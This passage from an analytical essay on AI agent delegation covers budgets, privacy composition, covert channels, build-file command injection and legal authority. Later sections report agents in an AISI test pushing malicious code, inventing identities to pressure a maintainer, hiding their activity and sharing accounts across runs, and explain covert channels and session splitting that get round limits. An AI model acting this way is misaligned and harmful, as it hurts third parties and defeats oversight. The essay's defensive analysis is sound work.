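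| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| List and history | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Theory of mind | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Self-voting | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Shared consensus | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

With reasoning only, the two weaker defenders probably did almost nothing to stop the attacker. Against Qwen, for instance, the attacker failed on 31.1% of sensitive questions, but it failed on harmless questions at the same rate, which suggests ordinary mistakes rather than refusals. A list and a history helped GPT-5 a great deal but did not help Qwen.

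No defence was both strict and accurate. The best combination, Gemini with shared consensus, blocked the sensitive question and answered its harmless partner in 61.8% of pairs. The attacker started with a correct plan, so the study does not show how often attackers would find one. But a stronger attacker than Qwen3-32B might have made fewer mistakes carrying it out.

### Thirty payments below the approval line

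Suppose a company lets a finance agent make payments of less than $10,000 without approval. The agent could make thirty payments of $9,900 each, spending $297,000 without anyone approving any of it. A limit on each action limits the total only if something else limits the number of actions. Lowering the threshold to $1,000 barely helps, since software can make 300 payments of $990 just as easily.

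A *cumulative budget* limits the total directly. Let B be the budget and c the amount already spent. When the agent proposes a payment of x, software outside the agent does the following:

1. It checks whether c + x ≤ B, and refuses the payment if not.
2. It adds x to c.
3. It makes the payment.

With a budget of $50,000, five payments bring c to $49,500 and the software refuses the sixth. As with banned pairs, the check and the addition have to happen as one step, or two simultaneous payments could both pass when the budget has room for only one. Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* requires this for its budgets and keeps approval for single high-impact acts as a separate check. That check is useful alongside the budget because a $50,000 limit alone would allow one fraudulent payment of $45,000.

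The budget works only as long as the counter keeps its value.

| When the counter returns to zero | How the agent makes all thirty payments |
|---|---|
| Never | It cannot, because the software refuses the sixth |
| At the start of each session | It opens six sessions and makes five payments in each |
| For each new delegate | It creates six delegates, and each makes five payments |
| Every midnight | It makes five payments a day for six days |

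A daily reset at least slows the agent down, which gives someone time to notice. A reset for each new session or delegate may cause no delay. Muruaga sets budgets at the start of a session and assumes that an attacker cannot operate across sessions. That assumption excludes *session splitting*, which got past the bans on combined acts. A safer design attaches the counter to whatever it protects. If the company keeps one running total for the bank account, every withdrawal counts toward it, no matter which session or delegate makes it.

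### Several delegates, each within its limits

Permission sets and amounts behave differently when a parent has more than one delegate. If D₁ ⊆ P and D₂ ⊆ P, then

D₁ ∪ D₂ ⊆ P,

so two delegates together hold no permission that the parent lacks. But if each delegate may spend up to the parent's budget B, then b₁ ≤ B and b₂ ≤ B give only

b₁ + b₂ ≤ 2B.

Ten such delegates could together spend 10B, ten times what their parent could spend alone. Each would still pass a check that its limit is no higher than the parent's.

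Muruaga's Blast Radius Monotonicity theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares parties along a single chain and doesn't require a delegate to count what its siblings spend.

A parent can avoid the problem by dividing its budget, such as by giving five delegates $10,000 each from $50,000. This may leave money unused with a delegate that doesn't need it. The division is also hard to check when the parent issues tokens offline, because a program that sees only one delegate's chain can't tell how much the parent promised to the others. A single shared counter lets any delegate use the remaining money, but every payment has to go through whoever keeps the count.

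Delegates can also add up when their permissions differ. Suppose one delegate may register new suppliers, another may enter invoices, and a third may pay any invoice from a registered supplier. None of them alone can send money to a stranger's account, but together they can. *Coalition logic*, a formal logic of what groups can achieve that Marc Pauly developed, describes this with a property called *superadditivity*. If [C]φ means that group C can force outcome φ, whatever everyone else does, then for groups C and D with no members in common,

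[C]φ ∧ [D]ψ → [C ∪ D](φ ∧ ψ).

If one group can force φ and a separate group can force ψ, then together they can force both. Here the first delegate can get the stranger registered, the second can get an invoice into the system, and the third can pay an invoice that meets those conditions. The payment needs all three results, so only the full group can force it. The groups must be separate because a single party may be able to force either outcome but not both, as when a traveller at a fork can go left or right.

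A parent that holds all three permissions, with no rule against combining them, could pay the stranger by itself. So the three delegates together can do more than each one's list of permissions suggests, but no more than the parent can. Superadditivity describes what the three could do together, not whether they would cooperate. People in three departments might refuse, but three agents that run the same model and read the same planted instruction could all comply without any arrangement between them.

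### A budget for privacy

For one kind of accumulation, mathematicians have worked out good limits. The payroll system above could add a small random error to each total, which would make subtraction less revealing. *Differential privacy* measures how much protection such noise provides. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases x and x′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible answers,

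Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, including a person's record can make any given answer at most about 10.5% more likely. If an observer thought there was a 50% chance the record was in the database, one answer could raise that to at most 52.5%.

Repeated answers wear the protection down. By the *basic composition* rule, k answers with a loss of ε each have a total loss of at most kε, because the factors of e^ε multiply. This assumes that every answer is as revealing as it could be. In practice, the noise makes some answers less revealing than others, and some even point the wrong way. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan used this in 2010 to prove the *advanced composition* rule. If one accepts a small extra allowance δ, which is roughly the probability that the limit fails, the total is at most

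ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

For 100 answers with ε = 0.1, the basic rule gives a total of 10. With δ = 0.00001, the advanced rule gives 4.80 + 1.05 = 5.85. The difference is large because ε is an exponent. The observer's odds could change by a factor of about 22,000 under the basic limit and about 350 under the advanced one. For ten answers, the basic rule gives 1.0 and the advanced rule gives 1.62, so the owner would use the basic rule.

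Both rules hold even if the observer chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. They also handle the collusion that defeats query histories, as long as the owner counts everyone's questions against one budget for the database. Two colleagues who each ask fifty questions then use up as much of the budget as one person who asks a hundred. But the owner must eventually stop answering.

### Leakage along a pipeline

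Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, study agents that work in a line, each passing its output to the next. Agent i has a secret Sᵢ and produces an output Oᵢ. They measure leakage by *mutual information*, written I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ), which is how much the output reveals about the secret on average. Suppose each agent keeps its own leakage to at most εᵢ. Their theorem limits what the last output reveals about all N secrets:

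I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ 2ᴺ⁻¹ε₁ + 2ᴺ⁻²ε₂ + … + ε_N.

Under this formula, five agents with a limit of 0.1 each could leak up to 3.1 in total. Limiting each agent therefore does not guarantee that the whole pipeline stays within the same limit. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri conclude that leakage grows exponentially with the length of the pipeline and that early agents matter most.

The first conclusion is right about the limits, but the exponential growth does not follow, because the theorem gives only an upper bound. The same assumptions yield a much smaller upper bound. Let Tᵢ be what Oᵢ reveals about the first i secrets together.

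1. Tᵢ equals what Oᵢ reveals about Sᵢ, plus what it reveals about the earlier secrets to someone who already knows Sᵢ.
2. The first part is at most εᵢ.
3. Agent i learns about the earlier secrets only from Oᵢ₋₁, so its output can't reveal more about them than Oᵢ₋₁ did.
4. The proof treats Sᵢ as independent of everything earlier in the pipeline, so knowing Sᵢ makes Oᵢ₋₁ no more revealing. The second part is therefore at most Tᵢ₋₁.
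5. Hence Tᵢ ≤ εᵢ + Tᵢ₋₁, and the total is at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N.

For the five agents, this gives 0.5 instead of 3.1, and early agents count no more than late ones. The total can still be five times what any one agent is permitted to leak.

Whether the delegates hold related data matters more than the doubling. Suppose the secret is a PIN digit, 7. One delegate publishes a random digit, 4. Another publishes the last digit of 7 + 4, which is 1. Either number alone reveals nothing about the PIN, but anyone who has both can subtract the first from the second, modulo 10, and recover the 7. When delegates hold related data, no limit on what each reveals separately can bound what they reveal together. Differential privacy's composition rules exclude this case because they require each answer to stay within its limit even for someone who has seen all the earlier answers.

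Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also ran pipelines of two to five small models. On medical exam questions, average leakage per agent with LLaMA-7B rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. When they penalised leakage during training, it rose only from 0.06 to 0.14. The penalty lowered success on harmless questions by six percentage points with either two or five agents. These results suggest that training can make each agent leak much less. The leakage figures are averages over the agents, so they do not measure the pipeline's total leakage or test the theorem's formula.

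### Effects without a common unit

An owner can budget money because every payment has an amount in dollars. Privacy loss is less tangible, but an owner can budget it too, because ε gives every answer a value on one scale, the owner can set that value in advance by choosing the noise, and a theorem limits the total. Most of an agent's actions have no such measure. For example, there is no agreed way to weigh the harm of deleting a file against the harm of offending a customer or exposing an address.

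In Muruaga's illustrative scores, using two shared documents counts for slightly more than sending one external email. Whether that is right depends entirely on the company's own judgement. Muruaga partly avoids the problem by setting separate ceilings, including one on irreversible effects and another on computing cost. But a simple count of irreversible effects would treat losing a draft and losing the accounts as equal.

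Harm also often adds up unevenly. Reading the same address again reveals nothing new. The first few reports of network faults are nearly harmless, but the last may expose the one link that keeps the network running. A score based on the average report would therefore greatly understate the harm from the last one. The owner could be cautious and score every report as if it were the last, but a single lookup might then use up the budget, and engineers could not do their jobs.

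Even ε measures only one kind of harm. If the intelligence agency released its headcount with ε = 0.1, the usual method would add an error of about ten people, which would hide whether any particular person works there. But a foreign government would still learn almost exactly how many people work there, and the agency may have classified the phone book to conceal that number.

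## Effects through channels that no permission covers

Budgets and permission systems can limit only the requests they process, but programs also affect their surroundings without requesting anything. They take a certain amount of time to finish, use memory that other programs then can't use, and slow down the computer. If an outsider can observe one of these effects, a delegate can use it to send a message, even though the delegate's row of the access matrix has no entry for that channel. The subset argument's first premise, that the list covers every way of affecting the world, is then false.

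### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can use someone else's program without letting it pass the customer's data to the program's owner. A tax program, for example, has to read the customer's income. If it gives wrong answers, the customer has them as evidence, but there will usually be no sign if it leaks the income to the program's owner.

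Lampson sorted the ways a program could leak into three kinds.

| Kind of channel | How the program leaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | It changes something the system stores, and its owner's program detects the change. | A temporary file that exists for 1 and does not exist for 0 |
| Legitimate | It hides data in something its owner is supposed to receive. | The amount on the customer's bill |
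| Covert | It uses an effect that nobody meant for communication. | Heavy use of the disk, which slows other programs |

Storage channels can be hard to recognise. Many systems stop one program from opening a file while another has it open. A tax program could open a file to signal 1 and leave it closed to signal 0. Another program, run by the tax program's owner, would keep trying to open the same file and record a 1 whenever it got an error. The tax program needs only read permission on the file and never writes anything.

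Lampson considered forbidding a confined program to call any other program, including the operating system. This would work, but few useful programs could run under it. His alternative allows calls to programs that are either confined themselves or trusted not to leak. The operating system has to be one of the trusted programs, so its designers must find and block every channel it offers. Lampson doubted that anyone could do this rigorously for a system of even moderate complexity. So an owner who has blocked every known channel still doesn't know whether the delegate has others.

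### Side channels and covert channels

Many researchers reserve *side channel* for leaks that nobody intends. *50 Ways to Leak Your Data* (Reardon, Feal and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of pizza deliveries to government buildings, which may reveal a political crisis. In a *covert channel*, two parties communicate on purpose. One program might alternate between heavy and light use of the processor, while another measures the load and reads it as ones and zeros. This use of "covert" is wider than Lampson's because it includes two programs that secretly pass data through a shared file.

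A delegate that can read customer records but can't send anything out could use a covert channel to pass the records to an outside partner. A delegate without access to the records might still learn something about them through a side channel, by observing a program that can read them. Trusting that program not to leak on purpose rules out a covert channel from it, but not a side channel.

Neither kind requires a bug. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly.

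### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines security by what users can observe rather than what they are permitted to do. One group of users is *noninterfering* with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

To state this exactly, let w be any sequence of commands from all the users of a system. Let w∖G be the same sequence with every command from group G deleted, and let out(w, u) be what user u sees after the system has carried out w. Then G does not interfere with group H if

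out(w, u) = out(w∖G, u)

for every sequence w and every user u in H.

A system can pass every access check and still fail this test. Suppose a delegate runs the first of these lines and an outsider then runs the second:

`if customer.owes_money: lock(calendar)`

`print(is_locked(calendar))`

The delegate may read the customer's record and lock a shared calendar. The outsider may check whether the calendar is locked, but may not read the record. The system therefore allows both lines. If the customer owes money, the delegate's line locks the calendar and the outsider sees "True". Without that line, the outsider would see "False", so the delegate interferes with the outsider. The outsider also learns something about the customer's finances.

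Noninterference is stricter than keeping the record secret. A delegate that locked the calendar every day at noon would also fail the test, although the lock would reveal nothing about any customer. Goguen and Meseguer therefore allow a policy to cover only some commands. The complaints delegate, for instance, must affect what the assistant sees because its job is to write a summary, but a policy could still require that none of its commands affect what outsiders see.

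Even an error message can break the rule. In one of Goguen and Meseguer's examples, a policy forbids commands that create, change or delete a certain file from having any effect on a user. If the file did not exist at the start, the system must keep reporting to that user that it doesn't exist, even after somebody creates it.

With this definition, the analyst doesn't have to list every channel but still has to list what users can observe. Goguen and Meseguer assume that the output function includes everything a user learns from the system, and they leave out whatever users learn elsewhere. If the analyst's model includes the text on the outsider's screen but not when it appears, a delegate could signal through delays even though the system satisfies the definition. Even a correct proof about an operating system's kernel covers only the outputs in the model.

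### How much a slow channel can carry

The *capacity* of a channel is the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. Even a channel with a capacity of one bit per second can carry 86,400 bits in a day. That is 10,800 bytes, or about 1,800 words of plain English text.

| Capacity | Total in a day | Time to send a 256-bit encryption key | Time to send 1,000 addresses of 50 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
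| 1 bit per second | 86,400 bits | 4 minutes | 4.6 days |
| 1 bit per minute | 1,440 bits | 4.3 hours | 278 days |
| 1 bit per hour | 24 bits | 10.7 days | 46 years |

Slowing a channel down protects a large database much better than it protects a key, because a key is so much smaller. If the database is encrypted and an outsider already has a copy, the key may be all they need.

Adding noise has a similar effect. Suppose a delegate sends one signal per second, each meaning 0 or 1, and the receiver misreads each signal with probability p. If the errors are independent, the capacity in bits per signal is

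C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With no errors, C is 1. If the receiver misreads 10% of signals, C is 0.53, or about 46,000 bits a day. At 40%, it is 0.029, or about 2,500 bits a day. Even at 49%, about 25 bits a day remain, because the delegate can spread each bit over many signals so that the errors average out. The capacity reaches zero only at exactly 50%, where the readings are unrelated to what the delegate sent. Lampson made the same point about programs that signal by slowing down a computer, noting that a suitable code will get the message through however small the effect is, as long as it is not zero.

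To end the leak, the owner has to make the observable effect independent of the secret. Lampson suggested letting the customer fix the effect in advance. A bill that can be any of 10,000 amounts can carry about 13 bits, but it carries none if the customer sets the price before the program runs, as on a purchase order. To prevent leaks through the load on the computer, the operating system would have to keep the program to a schedule the customer had set, by slowing it down or adding pointless disk accesses.

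Closing covert channels reduces performance, and may not be possible for every channel. Lecture notes from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply to Lampson by Steven Lipner. To close timing channels, each program would have to use a virtual clock that depended only on its own activity, but users can also judge time from outside the system. Slides from Portland State University (2007) quote Lipner's conclusion that closing covert channels seems to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". The slides attribute the problem to shared resources, which also make computers efficient. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to limit the channels' capacity and accept some leakage.

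### Phone apps that did not need the permission

To find out whether real apps use such channels, Reardon and colleagues collected 252,864 versions of 88,113 popular Android apps from the US Google Play Store. They ran each version on a real phone for ten minutes while a program tapped and swiped at random. They recorded what the app sent over the network, decrypted it where they could, and searched it for locations and identifiers that the app had no permission to read. They then reverse-engineered one app from each group of similar cases to see how it got the data, and searched the whole collection for the same code.

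| Data | How apps got it without permission | Apps seen sending it | Apps containing the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone's permanent identity number (IMEI) | Covert channel: an app with permission left it in shared storage | 13 | 159 |
| Phone's network address | Side channel: an unguarded request to the operating system | 42 | 12,408 |
| Wi-Fi router's address | Side channel: an unguarded system file, or the router itself | 5 | 355 |
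| Precise location | Side channel: location data stored in photos | 1 | 1 |

In these cases, Android required a permission for one way of getting the data but not for another. A router's address can also reveal a phone's location, because companies keep databases of where routers are. An app denied the "location" permission may therefore still learn that someone is at home, even though it can't get the phone's satellite reading.

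Some of the code was clearly deliberate. A library from the advertising company OpenX first requested the router's address in the approved way, and used the unguarded file only if the phone denied the request. The photo app Shutterfly, however, may just have been processing its users' photos.

The Independent's *Hundreds of Android apps steal your data even if you deny permission* put the total at up to 1,325 apps. Reardon and colleagues saw at most 61 apps send the data, so in most of the 1,325 they must have found only the code. Many apps with the code also didn't need a side channel. Of the 12,408 that could get the phone's network address this way, only 748 lacked permission to get it. But the tests probably missed some channels, since random taps can't log in to an account and some apps disguise what they send.

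Google paid the researchers a bounty and fixed many of the problems in Android 10. According to its Android Developers site, apps can no longer read the system's network-state files, only privileged apps can read permanent identifiers such as the IMEI, and new apps have a restricted view of shared storage by default. Reardon and colleagues objected that people whose phones could not run Android 10 would not get the fixes.

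Vlummens, Girish and colleagues (2026) found in *Bridges to Self* that Meta and Yandex had been linking people's web browsing to their identities in the companies' apps. When someone on an Android phone opened a website containing either company's tracking script, the script contacted that company's app on the same phone through an internal connection. Android gives apps ordinary network access when they are installed, and neither Android nor the browsers had a separate permission for these internal connections. Clearing cookies or browsing in private mode did not prevent the tracking.

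In April 2025, Vlummens and colleagues visited 100,000 popular websites from the United States with a browser that imitated an Android phone. Scripts on 17,368 of the sites tried to open an internal connection of the type Meta used, and Meta accounted for 99.2% of these. Yandex had used its own version since 2017. Both companies stopped on 3 June 2025, the day the researchers published their findings. That October, Chrome began asking users to approve many such connections. Vlummens and colleagues found further ways around the new protections but saw no one using them.

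### Speech from a motion sensor

Sensors can also reveal things that the phone has not stored anywhere. Most apps can read a phone's motion sensors without asking for permission. *EarSpy* (2022) notes that researchers have used these sensors to infer speech, touch-screen input and even a person's location indoors. The sensors can detect speech because a phone's loudspeaker shakes its case, and *Motion Sensor-based Privacy Attack on Smartphones* (2019) used the accelerometer to pick up these vibrations. Since Android 12, apps must declare a special permission to get more than 200 motion-sensor readings a second.

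In *Your Camera Can Hear You*, Ji, Wang and Zhang (2026) found a way around this limit. Phones use a gyroscope, which measures rotation, to steady the camera's picture, and many pass its readings to any app that is using the camera. The app needs permission for the camera, but not for the microphone or the faster sensor readings. Of the 50 phones tested, 26 supplied readings faster than the limit, and six supplied 800 to 1,000 a second. Four of these six had system-wide switches for the camera and microphone, but turning either off did not slow the readings.

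Ji and colleagues trained a speech recogniser on vibrations simulated from 960 hours of public recordings. They played 816 recordings of new speakers through each of the six fastest phones. To test the effect of limiting the rate of readings, they discarded some readings and trained a new recogniser for each lower rate.

| Readings per second | Word accuracy |
|---|---|
| 800–1,000 | 52.1% |
| 400–499 | 32.4% |
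| 160–200 | 2.3% |

The phones were playing at full volume on a hard table, which made the task easier. At 60% volume, accuracy at the highest rate fell to 19.2%. The method works only on sound from the phone's own loudspeaker, such as the other side of a speakerphone call, not on headphone audio or people talking in the room.

Ji and colleagues conclude that enforcing the limit of 200 readings a second would close the channel for continuous speech. Their results support this, but some information would still get through. Earlier attacks recognised individual digits and chosen words at around that rate. For one recording on one phone, Ji and colleagues estimated a capacity of 1,370 bits per second at the highest rate and 354 under the limit.

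A person on a phone call does not repeat or encode words for an eavesdropper, but a program sending data could choose sounds that survive the lower rate. At even a hundredth of the 354 bits per second, it could send a 256-bit key in a little over a minute. The same limit can therefore make a side channel nearly useless for transcribing speech while leaving a covert channel fast enough to send a key.

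### When a delegate has a channel its parent lacks

Ji and colleagues also found that one app can change what another can sense. When an app opened the camera, the shared gyroscope sent readings faster to other apps too. On five of the six phones, an app without permission for faster readings went from receiving about 200 a second to between 400 and 500, though its own permissions had not changed.

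A delegate can gain channels that the assistant lacks, because an access matrix does not record where a program runs or what it shares with others. For example, the assistant might run on the company's private server while its delegate runs on a rented machine alongside strangers' programs. Unlike the assistant, the delegate can then signal to a stranger by varying its use of the processor, and may learn something about the stranger's work from how fast its own work runs.

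An agent's location can affect which sensors it can read. A delegate on an employee's phone may be able to pick up speech through the phone's vibrations, while an assistant in a data centre has no such sensor. Agents can also differ in whether they control when their messages arrive. Suppose both agents may send customers only the fixed message "received". If the mail system holds the assistant's messages until midnight but sends the delegate's at once, only the delegate can convey information by replying quickly or slowly. In both cases, the delegate's permissions may be a strict subset of the assistant's.

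However, an extra channel does not always let the delegate achieve something its parent could not. In the complaints example, the assistant can email customer records to anyone, so a delegate that leaks them slowly through a shared processor only reaches the same result by another route. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* similarly notes that people with high security clearances do not need a covert channel to compromise secret data.

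If the company also takes away the assistant's email and every other way it has of sending data out, the delegate on the rented machine can leak records that the assistant, acting alone, cannot. Moving the delegate to the assistant's private server would remove this advantage without changing either agent's permissions.

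## Acts in one domain that become acts in another

A covert channel is dangerous because no permission covers it, but a delegate can also cause harm through a permitted act if something outside the permission system gives that act a further effect. For example, the same line of text may start a program, persuade a reader or create a debt. *Translation* occurs when an act permitted in one domain has an effect in another.

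### One movement under several descriptions

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined someone who flips a switch at home. This turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without the person knowing it, alerts a prowler. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains, Davidson held that the person performs one action with several descriptions. It is intentional under the description "turning on the light" but not under "alerting a prowler". Joel Feinberg used the term "accordion effect" for the way a description of what someone did can stretch to include the consequences.

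A permission describes an act in one way, such as "write to the shared folder", while the owner worries about another description of the same act, such as "publish customers' addresses". In the complaints example, both descriptions fit what the delegate did one afternoon. The software can check the first when the delegate asks to write, but the second becomes true only when the copying program runs that night, after the check.

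Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, studied how one act gives rise to another and called this *generation*. The University of Notre Dame's *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004) lists his four kinds of generation. The last column applies them to an AI agent.

| Kind | What links the two acts | Philosophers' example | Example for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | An effect | Flipping a switch turns on a light | Writing to a folder publishes a record |
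| Conventional | A rule or custom | Moving a chess piece checkmates an opponent | Sending "I accept" concludes a contract |
| Simple | A circumstance | Jumping 18 feet beats someone who jumped 15 | Sending news at eight breaks an embargo that ends at nine |
| Augmentation | A detail of how or when | Going for a run is also running at a certain speed | Replying is also replying slowly, which signals 0 |

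An owner can often break a causal link by changing a machine, as when the company switches off the copying program. Conventional links are harder to break, because once "I accept" reaches the other party, no setting on the company's server can stop it from counting as an acceptance.

### One act or several

Goldman disagreed with Davidson about how many acts there are. In *Action and Crime*, Goldman imagines that Ned's piano playing puts Dolly to sleep in one room and wakes Molly in another. If playing the piano and putting Dolly to sleep were the same act, they would have the same effects. But Ned's playing woke Molly, and his putting Dolly to sleep did not, so Goldman counts two acts. He also points out that a man may alert a burglar by turning on a floodlight, but does not turn on the floodlight by alerting the burglar. If these were one act, the relation should hold in both directions.

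Critics reply that Goldman's view produces too many acts. Someone who pumps water at noon while smiling seems to have done three pumpings. Goldman answers a similar objection by saying that only one of the acts is an instance of exactly the type "pumping", and the others belong to narrower types such as "pumping at noon". This avoids counting three pumpings but still leaves a great many acts. Davidson's defenders can also say that "putting Dolly to sleep woke Molly" is true and only sounds odd, as "he married his widow" does. Hornsby takes a middle position in *Anomalousness*, where Mary does several things, flipping the switch and turning on the light, but performs only one action.

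The addresses become public whichever side of the dispute is right. If writing the file and publishing it are one act, the software allows the publishing when it allows the writing. If they are two acts, the software allows the writing and never checks the publishing.

Whether writing a file and publishing it are one act or two affects how one should argue about authorisation. Someone might defend the delegate by saying that it was free to write the file, that writing the file was publishing it, and that it was therefore free to publish. On Goldman's view, the second step is false. Davidson would accept that step but could reply that people permit acts, as they intend them, under a description, so the defence fails on both views. Maher (2011), in *Action Individuation*, would distinguish the acts directly, by what licenses them and what they license. The company may require a manager's approval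 for publishing but not for saving a file, so on his view these are different acts. However, the software still receives only a request to save a file.

Anyone who sets limits must also decide how to count acts. Goldman notes that a person who drives drunk, too fast and on the wrong side of the road commits three offences in one drive. But the law should not punish one punch as both battery and aggravated battery. Goldman therefore groups all the acts that come from a single bodily movement into a tree, and treats the tree as the lawyers' "single act". An owner must likewise choose how to count an email to 1,000 customers, which is one message but 1,000 disclosures. A limit of ten emails a day would allow 10,000 disclosures to those customers.

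### Data that becomes instructions

Suppose a delegate may write files in a software project but may not run programs. The project has a *build system*, which assembles the finished software and tests it. To find out what to run, the build system reads a file that might contain the line

`test: python run_tests.py`

The program that stores the file treats this line as text, but the build system treats it as a command. If the delegate replaces the name of the test program with another, that program runs with the build system's permissions, which may include passwords for the company's servers. Permission to write this file is in effect permission to run programs on the build server. The access matrix may show the same entry, "write", for the project's meeting notes, even though writing those doesn't let the delegate run programs there. The build system is a deputy, like Hardy's compiler, but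 the delegate never has to call it.

A change to a program may go through several such steps. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) describes a change that begins as a person's request and becomes code written by a model. Automatic tests check it, a reviewer approves it, and another system puts it into use. This sequence gives a person a chance to stop the change before it affects customers.

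Some systems run proposed code before anyone has approved it. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, lets people propose changes to public projects. A project can run a job automatically when someone proposes a change, and some of these jobs have the project's passwords and permission to alter its code. If such a job runs the proposed code, someone who was only allowed to suggest a change can take control of the project. Google Cloud reports that a group it tracks as UNC6780 used this kind of trigger, among other methods, in attacks between February and May 2026. The group typically used the software packages it had compromised to spread programs that steal passwords and other credentials.

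Publishing a package can have the same effect on a larger scale. Anthropic describes an incident in which its model Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which people install most Python software. The upload only stores a file, but anyone who installs the package may run its code on their computer.

### Text that people act on

People also turn text into acts. An agent that may only send messages can get a server unplugged if a technician believes its message. Unlike a build system, which runs a valid command every time, a technician may ask questions or refuse, so the outcome depends partly on how persuasive the agent is. The technician's decision is still within the agent's reach if a message from the agent can bring it about. Courts often treat another person's free and informed decision as breaking the chain of responsibility,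 but that rule is about blame and doesn't change what the agent can cause.

In July 2026, agents under test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to get real people to act in this way. AISI was using the 122 runs mentioned earlier to compare an existing simulated network with a new one. Its *Incident Report* (2026) explains that staff had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full abilities, and had allowed internet access so the agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test.

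| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions as part of one sustained effort. It proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, researched the project's maintainers, and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the change. The agent also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

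Text also linked some of the runs. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts, although AISI was assessing the agents independently.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. The investigation found no resulting harm, but AISI says the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on people being careful. For example, one member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment.

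The permission in this case was internet access, which AISI thought of as a way to download tools. The same connection let the agents open accounts and write to strangers. AISI had not told them to avoid this, because that had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) calls this an "authority failure", in contrast to a "containment failure", in which an agent defeats security controls. Bhushan recommends narrowing an agent's authority at every step of delegation. That would have helped here only if somebody had first separated permission to download from permission to post. Even then, an agent that needed to post for its task could still have pressured a maintainer.

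The agent may have misunderstood what it was doing. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it reasoned that GitHub was probably real but appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. AISI calls the evidence on this point mixed. If the agent did believe this, its actions would have seemed like moves in an exercise, which are much less serious than deceiving a stranger.

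A faulty prompt explains some of the behaviour, because in several runs it led the agent to believe the challenge had no solution within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI observed few events, under conditions ordinary users do not have, so the figures do not show how often agents would behave this way elsewhere.

### Statements that create legal obligations

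A court can hold a company liable for a debt created by a statement the company never meant the speaker to make. In the English case *Watteau v. Fenwick* (1892), a man named Humble sold his beerhouse in Stockton-on-Tees to a firm of brewers and stayed on as manager. His name remained over the door and on the licence. The brewers allowed him to buy only bottled ales and mineral waters, and supplied everything else. But Humble bought cigars and Bovril on credit from Watteau, who had never heard of the brewers. When Watteau discovered that they owned the business, he sued them and won £22 12s. 6d.

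Lawyers often explain such results by *apparent authority*. If a principal (the party an agent acts for) leads an outsider to believe that the agent may do something, a private ban does not release the principal from the resulting contract. If the brewers had told Watteau that Humble ran the house for them, this rule would probably have bound them. But they had told him nothing, and their barrister argued that they were therefore not liable.

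Mr Justice Wills agreed that the brewers had not held Humble out as their agent, but found them liable anyway. He said that a principal is liable for acts "within the authority usually confided to an agent of that character", whatever limits the two have agreed. Otherwise, secret limits would defeat the claim of any supplier who dealt with a manager without knowing there was an owner. He compared the brewers to a sleeping partner, who is liable for what the active partner does in the ordinary course of business.

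The decision has had many critics. Rogers (2004), in *A Case harshly treated*, reports that most judges had distinguished or ignored it, although none had overruled it. Apparent authority is much better established, so an owner's main concern today is what customers and suppliers have reason to believe. The delegate's permission list does not record what they have reason to believe, and outsiders seldom see the list.

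The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished a *privilege*, the freedom to do something without breaching a duty, from a *power*, the ability to change people's legal position. Humble had the power to put the brewers in debt but not the privilege, because their agreement forbade it. Deleting an entry from a computer's access matrix usually prevents the act that the entry allowed, whereas the brewers' ban only made the act a breach of Humble's agreement with them.

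*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) reached a similar result by a different legal route. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets and applied, but the airline refused.

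A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees, for *negligent misrepresentation*. It found that the airline owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the false statement and lost money. The tribunal also rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

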